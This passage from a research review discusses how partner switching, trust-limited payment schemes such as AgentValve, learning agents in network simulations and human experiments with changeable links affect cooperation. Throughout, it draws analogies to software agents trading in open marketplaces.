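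Hu and colleagues suggest binding an identity cryptographically to the model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change resets the reputation. Honest agents would then become newcomers whenever their operators improved them. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, the dues would take about half a per cent of the gains from cooperation if an agent made 100 deals between changes, and about 5 per cent if it made 10. But if every new memory counted as a change, an agent could never build a record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that how finely to define a configuration is an open problem.

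### Scarce trust links

A marketplace could also accept that identities are cheap and limit what their holders can steal. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) designed a payment system for open markets on this principle. They cite measurements showing that a misleading rating in such markets can cost less than six cents to produce.

In AgentValve, each agent extends limited amounts of trust to particular others. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these links can together carry the full amount from buyer to seller. If honest agents extend two links of 10 units each to a group of fraudulent agents, at most 20 units are at risk at any moment. The fraudsters can add thousands of identities and trust one another without limit, but every payment to them from an honest buyer still has to cross those two links.

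A payment reserves capacity on the links it uses until the buyer gives feedback. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount it paid. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity is permanently lost on every link.

A new seller can buy its first link from one of a few trusted starting agents for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A seller that cheats immediately can therefore take no more than it paid. This solves the problem of setting e, because the price of an identity rises with the amount the newcomer can steal.

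Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under rules that simply added up positive reports, but under AgentValve it stayed at the capacity of the links from honest agents.

Honest agents lose some business because of this protection. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum payments and tried 100 payments between random pairs. Half went through under the loosest of three representative limits on routes, and 44 could not have gone through by any route. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, almost all payments succeeded under similar limits. Admitting a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for very small jobs.

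The limit also caps only the amount at risk at any one time. Satisfied buyers extend more trust, so a seller can behave well for a long time and then cheat on a larger scale. If buyers do not notice a bad job before the feedback deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. The scheme also depends on the starting agents being honest.

AgentValve makes changing partners harder than it would be in an open marketplace. A buyer can pay a seller it has paid before through its own direct link, but to pay a stranger it needs a chain of agents that trust one another. This may matter little if agents usually return to the same partners anyway. In the filtered Ethereum data that Zhang and colleagues used, 87 per cent of payments went to someone the payer had paid before.

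## Simulations of agents that copy or learn

Simulations can cover agents that have many partners and change both partners and strategies as they go. The formulas for fast linking assume that links settle long before anyone changes strategy, and the models of leaving assume that agents deal with one partner at a time.

In the older simulations, agents copy neighbours that earn more. In the newer ones, agents learn by trial and error from their own earnings, and they can also learn which partners to leave.

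### How quickly cooperators must leave defectors

Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents playing the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Half of them cooperated at the start, and all began with the same number of links (10, 20, 30 or 40, depending on the run). At each step, either a random agent compared its total earnings with those of a random neighbour and perhaps copied that neighbour's strategy, or two linked agents reviewed their link.

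In simulations described in a review, agents try to move their links away from defectors. If a cooperator wants to leave a defector that wants to stay, the outcome is random, but the agent that earns more is more likely to prevail. The odds were nearly even in these simulations. A cooperator with 30 links, half of them to cooperators, earns 0 and a defector with the same links earns 30, but the cooperator still succeeds in leaving 46 per cent of the time.

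The time-scale ratio is the number of link reviews per strategy comparison. When agents had 30 links each, cooperators disappeared at low ratios and took over the whole population once the ratio passed about 4. On a fixed network with that many links per agent, the b/c > k rule would require b to exceed 30c.

Each review concerns only one of the population's 15,000 links, so at a ratio of 4 an agent takes part in about eight reviews between two of its own strategy comparisons. Cooperators can therefore win without reviewing all 30 partners before each strategy comparison. A software agent that reviewed every supplier between two changes of its prompt would be well above this threshold, if it could recognise defectors.

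The critical ratio rises with the number of links, because cooperators have more bad links to drop. It also rises with the strength of selection, because defectors' higher earnings then count for more.

Near the critical ratio, links became very unevenly distributed. Only a few cooperators survived the early rounds, and agents dissatisfied with their partners kept moving links to these cooperators. The cooperators became hubs, which made them harder to displace. At higher ratios, more cooperators survived and competed for links, so links were distributed more evenly.

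All agents in this model are equally ready to leave a bad partner. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008) found that competition between cooperators and defectors leads to an arms race to change ties faster. Software agents may already be near the end of such a race, since both cooperators and defectors can switch partners in seconds.

### Who copies whom

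Santos and colleagues let a random agent copy one of its neighbours. Takesue (2017), in *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma*, compared three ways for strategies to spread, for which plain labels are pull, push and coin flip:

- Pull: a random agent may copy a random neighbour, as in the model of Santos and colleagues.
- Push: a random neighbour may copy the random agent.
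- Coin flip: the simulation picks a random link, and chance decides which of the two agents may copy the other.

Under all three rules, an agent is more likely to copy another if the other earns more. Takesue simulated 1,000 agents with an average of eight links each. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned slightly more than 1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Only links between two defectors could change. One of the two dropped the other and linked to a random agent, so cooperators never left defectors.

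Without partner switching, the three rules gave the same level of cooperation. With switching, they gave very different results:

| Copying rule | Defector earns 1.05 from a cooperator | Defector earns 1.3 from a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | A little switching greatly increases cooperation | A little switching is enough for cooperation |
| Push | Cooperation peaks at a middle speed and suffers when switching is fast | Switching does not help |
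| Coin flip | A little switching greatly increases cooperation | Cooperation peaks at a middle speed |

Pull and push give different results because cooperators end up with more links. Defectors keep dropping one another, while links to cooperators stay in place. An agent with many links is a neighbour of many others, so a neighbour picked at random is likely to be a cooperator. Others copy this neighbour under pull, while it copies them under push.

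For example, suppose half the agents are cooperators with 12 links each and half are defectors with 4. If the links are otherwise random, a random neighbour is a cooperator three times out of four. If earnings did not affect copying, defectors would become cooperators three times as often as cooperators became defectors under pull, but only a third as often under push. Under coin flip, the two changes would be equally common.

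Takesue simulated this case by making copying independent of earnings. Pull still led to full cooperation with a little switching, push suppressed cooperation, and coin flip favoured neither strategy. Some of the cooperation in models with pull therefore does not depend on what cooperators earn. Takesue infers that this effect also contributed to cooperation in earlier studies where weak selection favoured it, including that of Santos and colleagues.

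The middle speed is best under coin flip. Switching gives cooperators more links and so higher total earnings, but very fast switching also gives defectors more chances to find cooperators, which cannot drop them.

Partner change was very fast in some of these runs. When 99 of every 100 steps were link reviews, each link was reviewed about 25 times between an agent's consecutive strategy comparisons. Cooperators still did best under pull and worst under push.

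Both pull and push are plausible for software. An operator that looks at its agent's busiest partners and adopts their prompts resembles pull. A vendor that persuades the companies it deals with to install its configuration resembles push, and a company whose cooperative agent has many partners would then hear from many such vendors.

### Separation instead of conversion

Very fast partner switching can also separate cooperators from defectors before either strategy has spread to all agents. In the model from *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2018), each step concerns a link between a cooperator and a defector. Either the two compare earnings and one copies the other, or the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random agent. A run ends when no links between cooperators and defectors remain, which can leave both types surviving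 in separate networks.

The simulations had 1,000 agents with an average of 10 links each, and half the agents started as cooperators. They played a donation game with a constant added to every payoff. When b was 5c, the final share of cooperators was 50 per cent if agents never copied. It rose as copying became more common, then fell to zero when copying made up about 40 per cent of the steps. When b was only 1.25c, the share fell to zero when copying made up about 10 per cent of the steps.

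If agents rarely copy one another, cooperators leave defectors before converting any of them. The cooperators are safe, but the defectors, who make up half the population, go on defecting against one another. Lee and colleagues conclude that frequent rewiring can directly support cooperation but sometimes lowers its overall level. Software agents that switch partners every minute and change strategy once a day could divide in the same way, with honest agents dealing mostly with one another.

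Lee and colleagues also tried a version in which defectors drop one another to look for new partners to exploit. Runs could then end either with cooperators linked only to each other and defectors without partners, or with no cooperators.

### Learning whom to leave

An agent that copies has to know what others earn, while a reinforcement learner needs to know only its own earnings. It tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns in each situation, and gradually chooses the better ones more often.

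Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini combined the two methods in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024). Their agents copied strategies as in the model of Santos and colleagues but had to learn when to leave a partner. In a review, each agent saw the other's strategy and chose to stay or leave. If either left, one of the two, chosen at random, got a new link to a random agent, and the other earned nothing from that review.

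Two habits became common. One was Out-for-Tat, staying with cooperators and leaving defectors, much like conditional dissociation in the theory of leaving. The other was staying with everyone, which Leung and colleagues call loyalty. More than 90 per cent of agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first 200,000 of a million steps.

The outcome depended on the time-scale ratio. If agents reviewed links often enough, cooperation spread and almost everyone kept using Out-for-Tat. Otherwise, defection spread and some agents became loyal, because an agent that left a defector would probably get another one.

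When Leung and colleagues imposed the leaving rule, Out-for-Tat, from the start instead of making agents learn it, cooperation prevailed at lower ratios, and the difference grew with the number of links. Cooperation also did better when agents adopted the rule quickly and copied strategies slowly. Defectors earn more in the early stages, so an agent that copies quickly picks up a strategy that will soon stop doing well.

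However, when every agent followed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation fell again at very high ratios. Agents dropped defectors so fast that pairs of defectors became cut off from everyone else. Agents in this model cannot lose their last link and can copy only their neighbours, so the two defectors could not separate or copy a cooperator. A software agent can usually drop its last partner, and its operator can look for better strategies anywhere, so this problem may matter less in practice.

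Agents also have more trouble learning to leave partners if none are worth keeping. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents learned both how to play and how to rewire their connections, and they reliably learned to ostracise others only if some agents cooperated unconditionally.

### Why learners need to differ

When agents also learn whether to cooperate, they usually end up defecting if they cannot choose their partners. Russell and colleagues studied policy-gradient learners, which make an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow it. They proved that these learners end up defecting if they always switch partners, and the proof also covers learners that always stay with the same partner.

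They also worked out when Out-for-Tat can change this. In their version, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. If each learning episode lasts two rounds, the population becomes more cooperative when

b × Var > 2c

where Var is the variance between agents in the probability of cooperating. A variance of zero means that everyone cooperates equally often. A new partner is then no better or worse on average than the old one, so losing a partner costs nothing.

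The variance of a probability cannot exceed one quarter, so this formula requires b to be more than 8c, although Russell and colleagues state only the weaker condition that b must exceed 4c. The requirement is weaker for longer episodes, because a good partnership then has more time to produce benefits.

Under Out-for-Tat, the population in this model becomes more cooperative than it was at the start, but not fully cooperative. The average dynamics stop while agents still differ.

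### Learning both how to play and whom to play with

In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2025), Fan, Leung and Turrini showed that simulated learners can reach full cooperation on a network. They took the linking model of Pacheco and colleagues and replaced its copying and fixed linking habits with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method.

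The simulations had 100 agents, all linked to one another at the start. When two cooperators played each other, each earned 3, and when two defectors played each other, each earned 0. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator lost 1. Each episode contained 1,500 games, or about 30 per agent, and the agents updated their estimates only at the end of an episode.

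Before a game, each player saw the other's most recent action, even if that action had been towards somebody else. Between games, random pairs of agents reviewed their links:

- Two linked agents saw each other's last action, and either could cut the link unless it was an agent's only one.
- Two unlinked agents knew only their own last action, and both had to agree before a link formed.

Agents earned nothing directly from making or cutting links. They had to learn the value of a link from the games that followed.

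With one review per game on average, which is a time-scale ratio of 1, the population went through four phases:

| Episodes | What agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | To defect, and increasingly to accept new links |
| 500 to 7,000 | To leave defectors and keep cooperators (Out-for-Tat), while agents that always defected fell to about half |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | To cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors (tit-for-tat) |
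| From 10,000 | To cooperate always or play tit-for-tat, until everyone cooperated |

The order makes sense because leaving a defector helps an agent almost immediately, by removing the risk of losing 1 in each game with that partner. Tit-for-tat helps only after other agents have responded to it, so it takes longer to learn. Out-for-Tat limits the losses from cooperating long enough for agents to discover tit-for-tat. As tit-for-tat spreads, defectors earn less and start to cooperate too.

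In the second phase, agents that had started to cooperate had few links, because they had cut off the many defectors around them. Once the defectors had changed their behaviour, unconditional cooperators regained links.

### Why medium speeds are worst

Fan and colleagues then varied the ratio from 0 to 1, with 200 runs at each setting and up to 200,000 episodes per run. The number of games per episode stayed the same, so a lower ratio meant fewer link reviews. The third column follows from the number of possible pairs, 4,950.

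| Time-scale ratio | Link reviews per episode | A given pair comes up every | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random matching) | None | Never | Under 20% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 3,300 episodes | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | 15 to 90 | 330 to 55 episodes | About 40% |
| About 0.1 or 0.2 to 1 | 150 or 300 to 1,500 | 33 or 17 to 3 episodes | 100% |

Fan and colleagues put the start of full cooperation at 0.1 in their text and at 0.2 in a caption. Between these extremes, cooperation first falls and then rises as partner changes become more frequent.

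Cooperation is high on the right of the V because agents can cut links with defectors before they learn to defect themselves. In the middle, agents can't cut these links fast enough, so defectors keep fairly many of them and most agents learn to defect.

The recovery at low ratios surprised Fan and colleagues, because Pacheco and colleagues found none in their model. Fan and colleagues suggest that over a very long run, even rare reviews remove most links, which leaves agents with few partners, and sparse networks favour cooperation. An agent with only one or two partners also meets the same partner again soon after cheating it, which probably makes tit-for-tat more effective.

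Sparse links also favour cooperation among learners on fixed networks. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep reinforcement learners on 300 different networks, with b = 5c. Each learner met random neighbours and saw its opponent's last action. Most runs ended in complete defection on random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, or about six or more neighbours per agent. Networks with few links and long paths between agents produced more cooperation.

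But having few links cannot fully explain the dip, because a similar one appears when the number of links stays the same. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, simulated 50,000 agents with four links on average. Each agent learned separately how to treat each neighbour. Only a cooperator could cut a link, and only when the neighbour had defected. It then looked for a new partner that behaved much as it did.

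Agents could act in every round but could rewire only every so often:

- When they could rewire in every round, more than 90 per cent of actions were cooperative for most games with b above about 6.6c.
- When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply, especially if b was below about 7.7c.
- When they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered, but only when the temptation to defect was small.

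One chance to rewire per 100 rounds corresponds to a ratio of about 0.01, which is also in the middle of the V in Fan and colleagues' results. Weng and Lee explain the two sides of the V differently. Frequent rewiring lets cooperators escape bad partners quickly, and rare rewiring lets them judge a partner on its total payoff over a long period. At rates in between, agents suffer from bad partners for some time without learning enough about them.

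The position and size of the dip in cooperation depend on how agents learn. Agents that only reacted to whether recent payoffs satisfied them did worst when they could rewire every 1,000 rounds. The dip was much smaller for agents that could find cooperators. At b = 6.6c, learners that looked for cooperators or for similar agents kept cooperation above 80 per cent at every rewiring speed.

A company's agent that deals with a supplier under a contract for a few hundred deals could be changing partners at such a medium speed. It would be locked in long enough to learn to defect when treated badly, but perhaps not long enough to build a lasting relationship. This is only an analogy, since software agents do not usually learn from scratch in this way.

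### How far these results reach

Fan and colleagues tested ratios only up to 1, so their agents reviewed at most one link per game on average. A software agent could drop a partner and compare a dozen others between two deals. But the ratio is per game, and agents change their habits much more slowly than they play. At a ratio of 1, a given pair came up for review about once every three episodes, while a shift from one phase to the next took thousands of episodes. If only lasting changes of habit count as strategy changes, partners were already changing much faster than strategies.

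The same 100 agents also stayed for the whole run, so a defector could not come back under a new name. Every partner could see an agent's last action before a game and during each review of a link, which is much more information than an open marketplace without ratings would provide.

Tit-for-tat is therefore stronger in this model than in its usual form. An agent that cheats one partner will face defection from the next, even one it has never met. The visible record also protects an agent in its first game with a stranger, whereas in the theory of leaving without records, somebody has to bear a loss in that game.

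Learning also took a long time. By episode 20,000, when just over 80 per cent of agents cooperated, each had played about 600,000 games. At one game a minute, that would take more than a year.

### Identity without a record

Son and colleagues also let each learner choose its opponent from the other 31. In some runs, the learner saw the opponent's last one, five or ten actions. In others, it also saw a number that identified the opponent.

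Without identities, the length of the record made no significant difference to cooperation. With identities, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent when agents could see only one past action, and rose above 50 per cent again when they could see five or ten.

Identities harmed cooperation because they helped defectors choose their victims. Defectors learned which agents always cooperated and which retaliated, and picked the ones that always cooperated. A longer record made up for this by letting agents judge each other's behaviour more accurately. So lasting names alone do not necessarily protect cooperators. A registry that gives every software agent a permanent number but little information about its past could help defectors keep track of easy targets.

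### Learning to distrust strangers

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) simulated 20 learners that played in pairs. After each round, either partner could leave, and those without a partner formed new pairs at random. An agent knew nothing about a new partner in their first round together. It could learn one way of treating new partners and another for all later rounds.

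An agent earned 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperated, 1 when both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each episode lasted 20 rounds.

Within 100 episodes, most agents learned to defect against strangers. Some learned to defect against a cooperating partner and then leave immediately to find another to exploit. Most learned to stay after the first round, because a new partner would almost certainly defect. In later rounds, Out-for-Tat became common first, followed by tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. After five million episodes, about 75 per cent of outcomes were mutual cooperation.

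Russell and colleagues call the opening defection a "hazing period". It works like the trust-building period in the theory of leaving, but here nobody told the agents to use one. If they had all stayed together and cooperated after the first round, 95 per cent of outcomes would have been mutual cooperation.

With these payoffs, one round of hazing is not quite enough to deter cheats. Two agents that defect once and then cooperate for 19 rounds each earn 2.9 per round. An agent that defects in the first two rounds and then leaves could earn 1 and then 5, or 3 per round, if every new partner cooperated in the second round. Cooperation survives because new partners often defect in that round too, since defectors accumulate among the agents looking for a partner, as in the theory of leaving. By the end of a representative run, the cooperators had paired up and the defectors could exploit only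 one another.

With two hazing rounds, the same kind of cheat would earn only 2.3 per round, compared with 2.8 for a lasting pair. When Russell and colleagues let agents behave differently in the first, second and later rounds, most learned to defect in the first two and cooperate afterwards. But mutual cooperation was lower, at about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes.

The extra hazing round accounts for only five percentage points of the difference. Russell and colleagues attribute the rest to the larger number of possible strategies and to frequent switching, which made it harder for agents to learn which behaviour was beneficial in the long run.

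Five million episodes of 20 rounds are 100 million games for each agent, which would take about 190 years at one deal a minute. Software agents are therefore unlikely to pick up such habits from their own deals, but they could do so through training in simulated markets or from a prompt that tells them to start small with strangers.

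## Experiments with people who can change partners

Simulated learners took thousands of episodes to learn to leave defectors. People already have this habit, and in experiments they drop uncooperative partners within a few rounds. Researchers can therefore see in a session of an hour or two how being free to switch partners affects cooperation, and how much the effect depends on how quickly people can switch.

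When people repeatedly play a cooperation game in a fixed group, cooperation typically starts at 50 to 60 per cent and falls to about 10 per cent in the last few rounds. *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) gives the usual explanation, that perhaps half of all people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as enough others do and gradually stop if they are stuck with people who contribute nothing. In most of the theory, agents instead change strategy because someone else earns more.

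### Neighbours that never change

On a fixed network, theory predicts that cooperation does well if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours. Early tests with people found little sign that networks mattered. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people contribute to funds that they shared with their neighbours. Average contributions did not differ significantly across five networks, which ranged from separate cliques to random links.

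Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2012. Two neighbours earned 7 each if both cooperated. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero. One network was a grid of 625 people with four neighbours each, and the other gave 604 people between 2 and 16 neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who repeated the design with language models, report how often the people cooperated:

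| Network | Same neighbours throughout | Neighbours reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 32.2% |

Cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher when people kept the same neighbours. The uneven network did only slightly better than the grid, although some theory predicts a large advantage. But Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

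Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argue in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that the benefit-to-cost ratio in most earlier experiments was too low for the number of neighbours. Suri and Watts's game, for example, had the equivalent of a ratio of 2.67 with five neighbours, so theory predicted that the network would not help cooperation.

Their own experiments placed people on a ring. Cooperating cost c = 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour b units. In the first, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a b/c of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were permanent and declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round.

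In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds with two, four or six neighbours and a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation stopped falling in the second half of the game. It kept falling in the other six, and also in those three when the researchers completely reshuffled the neighbours. So keeping the same neighbours can help sustain cooperation among people too.

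People may cooperate when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours for a different reason than in the theory, where agents copy successful neighbours. Above that threshold, a cooperator breaks even if just one neighbour cooperates. People who cooperate whenever it leaves them no worse off would therefore follow the same rule without copying anyone.

Clusters of cooperators also depend on people behaving steadily. When the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was high enough, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the other combinations of b/c and number of neighbours. Even at the lower rate, the b/c that theory requires rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four.

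### Links that people can change

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) compared fixed networks with ones that were reshuffled at random every round, ones that players could change occasionally, and ones that players could change often. Nearly 800 volunteers took part in groups of 20 to 30, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011). Cooperators helped all their neighbours at once, the benefit b was twice the cost c, and players had 3.25 neighbours on average, so theory predicted that a fixed network would not protect cooperation.

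Cooperation decayed on the fixed and reshuffled networks and when players could change links only occasionally, but it stayed high when they could change links often. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

This seemed to confirm that partner change helps only above a critical speed, but Wang and colleagues point out that the experiment tested only two speeds and found a small effect. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) had found more cooperation when people could break links after each round. In both experiments, the researchers chose at random who could link with whom, and nobody could refuse a new partner.

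Wang and colleagues ran 12-round games in which 24 players started with five partners each. Two cooperators earned 4 each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1. Depending on the game, players could make one, three or five partner changes every one, three or six rounds. Anyone could drop a partner without their consent, but a new partner had to agree. Everyone could see what every player had done in up to five previous rounds.

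When players could change links every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent until near the end of the game, then collapsed. One change every three rounds, for a total of three in the game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly. Further increases in speed helped less and less, and Wang and colleagues found no critical speed. When players could change links only once, halfway through the game, the effect was mostly small.

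Players rarely punished defectors by leaving them. Only about 10 per cent of link changes were cuts, and when links could change every round, cooperators accepted roughly 40 per cent of defectors' link proposals. This makes sense because a new link to a cooperator brought 4 points, while dropping a defector saved only 1. In the fastest games, almost everyone was linked to almost everyone else by round four. When some players then began to defect, cooperators started defecting too instead of cutting links.

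Wang and colleagues therefore ran 12 more games in which a cooperator paired with a defector lost 5 and two defectors lost 1 each. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, more than 90 per cent of players cooperated in 9 of the 12 rounds. The share of link changes that were cuts rose to 22 per cent. Letting players change all 23 possible links every round brought no appreciable gain over letting them change five.

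The size of the payoffs matters here, as it does in active linking, where adding the same amount to every payoff moved the tipping point. A software agent that can deal with hundreds of sellers at once resembles the players in the first set of games. If it gains more by adding a good seller than by dropping a bad one, and bad sellers do it little harm, it may never drop them.

### Can partners change too fast?

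Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, tested a wider range of speeds of partner change and found that the fastest was not the best. They recruited 1,529 people for 90 games averaging 17 players each. A cooperator paid 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100. After each of 15 rounds, the researchers picked a fixed percentage of all possible pairs. One randomly chosen player in each pair saw the other's last choice and alone decided whether the two should be linked.

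About 65 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation visibly declined when the researchers picked 0, 30 or 100 per cent of pairs per round, but held fairly steady when they picked 70 per cent. Shirado and colleagues put less emphasis on where cooperation peaked than on its fall on either side, which is sensible with only ten games at each percentage.

When links changed slowly, players wanted more links and accepted defectors to get them. When links changed very quickly, cooperators cut their links to defectors, but defectors kept forming new ones. Cooperators cut these links faster than defectors formed them only at rates of 70 to 90 per cent. Cooperators with many defecting neighbours switched to defection. A cooperator had an even chance of switching when 42 per cent of its neighbours cooperated, but a defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when 86 per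 cent did.

The rule for forming links probably explains much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Suppose cooperators always cut links with defectors when they get to decide, and defectors always link to cooperators. Each decides half of the time, so a cooperator and a defector end up linked about half of the time, however fast links change. If new links needed both players' consent, the cooperator could cut the link once and then refuse every proposal.

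This simple calculation cannot explain why cooperation fell at the highest speeds, because speed cancels out of it. Shirado and colleagues attribute the fall to the links that cooperators formed with defectors in the first rounds, and to a group of players who defected whatever happened to them. They expect the results would differ if links needed consent.

The players also differed in experience. In the games run by Wang and colleagues, 108 people filled 2,256 places, so each played about 21 games on average. In the experiment of Shirado and colleagues, everyone played once. Experienced players may have learned that cooperation lasts until near the end of a game.

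The peak at a middle speed looks like the opposite of the dip that Fan and colleagues found in simulated learners, but the speeds hardly overlap. A given pair came up for review about once every 100 games that an agent played in the fastest of those simulations, and about once every 20 rounds in the slowest human games with changeable links.

Requiring the seller's consent may matter a great deal when the traders are software. If a marketplace lets any buyer send work to any seller, sellers are in a position similar to that of players in the games of Shirado and colleagues, because a buyer that never pays can keep coming back. If sellers can recognise and refuse buyers, a cheat can reach each seller only until that seller refuses it.

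### A price on new partners

Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2014) charged students for changing partners, which was free in all the experiments above. They assigned 400 students to 40 groups of ten. Each student had at most three partners at a time and played a separate game with each of them in every one of 30 rounds. Two cooperators earned 25 cents each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator lost 10.

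In a quarter of the groups, partners never changed. In the others, either partner could break a link after any round, and a program then assigned each a random new partner from the other people without one. The replacement cost nothing, 10 cents or 50 cents, depending on the group.

Students broke fewer links when new ones cost more. When a new link cost 50 cents, they broke only 2.5 per cent of their links but still cooperated about 20 per cent more than students whose partners never changed. Cooperation did not differ significantly among the three prices, so being able to leave a partner seems to matter more for cooperation than actually leaving.

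Students were also more likely to cooperate with a new partner if they had paid 50 cents for the link than if it was free. When a defector remained their partner, students defected in return 75 per cent of the time if new links cost 10 cents and 65 per cent of the time if they were free.

In theory, a cheat does badly only if each new partnership costs enough. A student who found a new cooperator to cheat in every round would earn 40 cents from each if links were free and 30 cents if they cost 10 cents, but would lose 10 cents if they cost 50. Staying with a cooperator earned 25 cents. Only the highest price would have made cheating less profitable than staying, so the price alone cannot explain why cooperation was high with free links. With only nine possible partners, a cheat would soon have run out of people who didn't know about the cheating.

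Students who both cooperated almost never parted, even when breaking the link was free. Only 12 of 5,040 mutually cooperative outcomes ended in a broken link. In the theory, easy switching is dangerous because agents also leave good partners, but that danger did not arise in the experiment. However, all cooperators were worth the same and nobody could offer a lower price, so students had little reason to leave one cooperator for another.

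### When only some partners can change

Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, asked whether the freedom to leave some partners affects how people treat the partners they cannot leave. They recruited 334 students in 20 groups of 12 to 24. Each student started with about four partners and could treat each one differently. Cooperating cost 50 units and gave the partner 100.

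Each group played 12 rounds on a fixed network, 12 on a changeable one and 12 on a mixed one, in random order. On the changeable network, players could replace one partner every three rounds if the new partner agreed. On the mixed network, about half the links were permanent, and players knew which. In half of the groups, players who were choosing a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated. In the last three rounds on each network, cooperation was as follows:

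| Network | No records | Records when choosing partners |
|---|---|---|
| All links changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Half changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All links fixed | 70% | 73% |

On the mixed networks, players cooperated in 88.5 per cent of decisions about changeable links and 81.1 per cent of decisions about permanent ones. Both figures were significantly higher than on the fixed networks. The difference did not depend on records, so players were not simply keeping up a good reputation to attract new partners. Cooperation rose after each chance to change partners, and players cooperated more in the round after a partner dropped them, including with partners who could not leave them. Players whom a partner had dropped two, three or four rounds earlier were no more cooperative than others.

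In this experiment, one change every three rounds was enough, whereas slow change had failed in the 2011 experiment by Rand and colleagues. Players in 2011 had to treat all neighbours alike, so they could not punish a defector without also hurting cooperative neighbours. The students could defect against a defector alone, which probably explains why most of them cooperated even on fixed networks. Software agents can usually treat partners separately too.

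*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, reports a larger experiment with 2,675 people. Cooperation depended on how clustered the links were at the start when links were fixed, but not when they could change. Records influenced whom people chose as partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether links could change. This supports the idea that a population with partner choice doesn't need protected neighbourhoods, at least in groups of this size.

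Outside help with partner choice can raise cooperation further. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks, some of which also included simple programs. When the programs intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end. A marketplace could influence partner choice in a similar way when it recommends sellers.

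### Conditions that software agents may not meet

The experiments with changeable links have much in common:

| Experiment | Group size | Rounds | Partners per person | Chances to change links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | 12 | 5 at first, then up to 23 | Every 1, 3 or 6 rounds |
| Shirado and colleagues | About 17 | 15 | About 3 at first, then about 10 | 0 to 100% of pairs each round |
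| Bednarik and colleagues | 10 | 30 | At most 3 | Every link, every round |
| Harrell and colleagues | About 17 | 12 per network | About 4 at first | One link every 3 rounds |

Players kept the same letter, number or pseudonym throughout a game, so no one could cheat and come back under a new name. The groups were small enough that players could recognize a cheat from memory alone. The results therefore apply better to marketplaces that tie agents' identities to their owners than to those where agents can change names.

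Players also learned for certain, after every round, whether each partner had cooperated. The translation buyer may not know this, and without that knowledge the freedom to leave is of little use. *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information can hurt cooperation in networks where people can change partners. Software agents can look up a public record almost for free, but someone still has to check the work.

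The small groups limited how many victims a defector could find. Everyone also played the same number of rounds, so a defector could not play more rounds by finding partners faster, as a software agent might.

In these experiments, players chose whether to cooperate or defect every round, and any given link could change at most once per round. None of the experiments therefore tested links that change hundreds of times between two changes of strategy, as might happen with an agent whose behaviour changes only when its prompt does. An agent that adjusts its behaviour during each conversation is closer to the people in the experiments.

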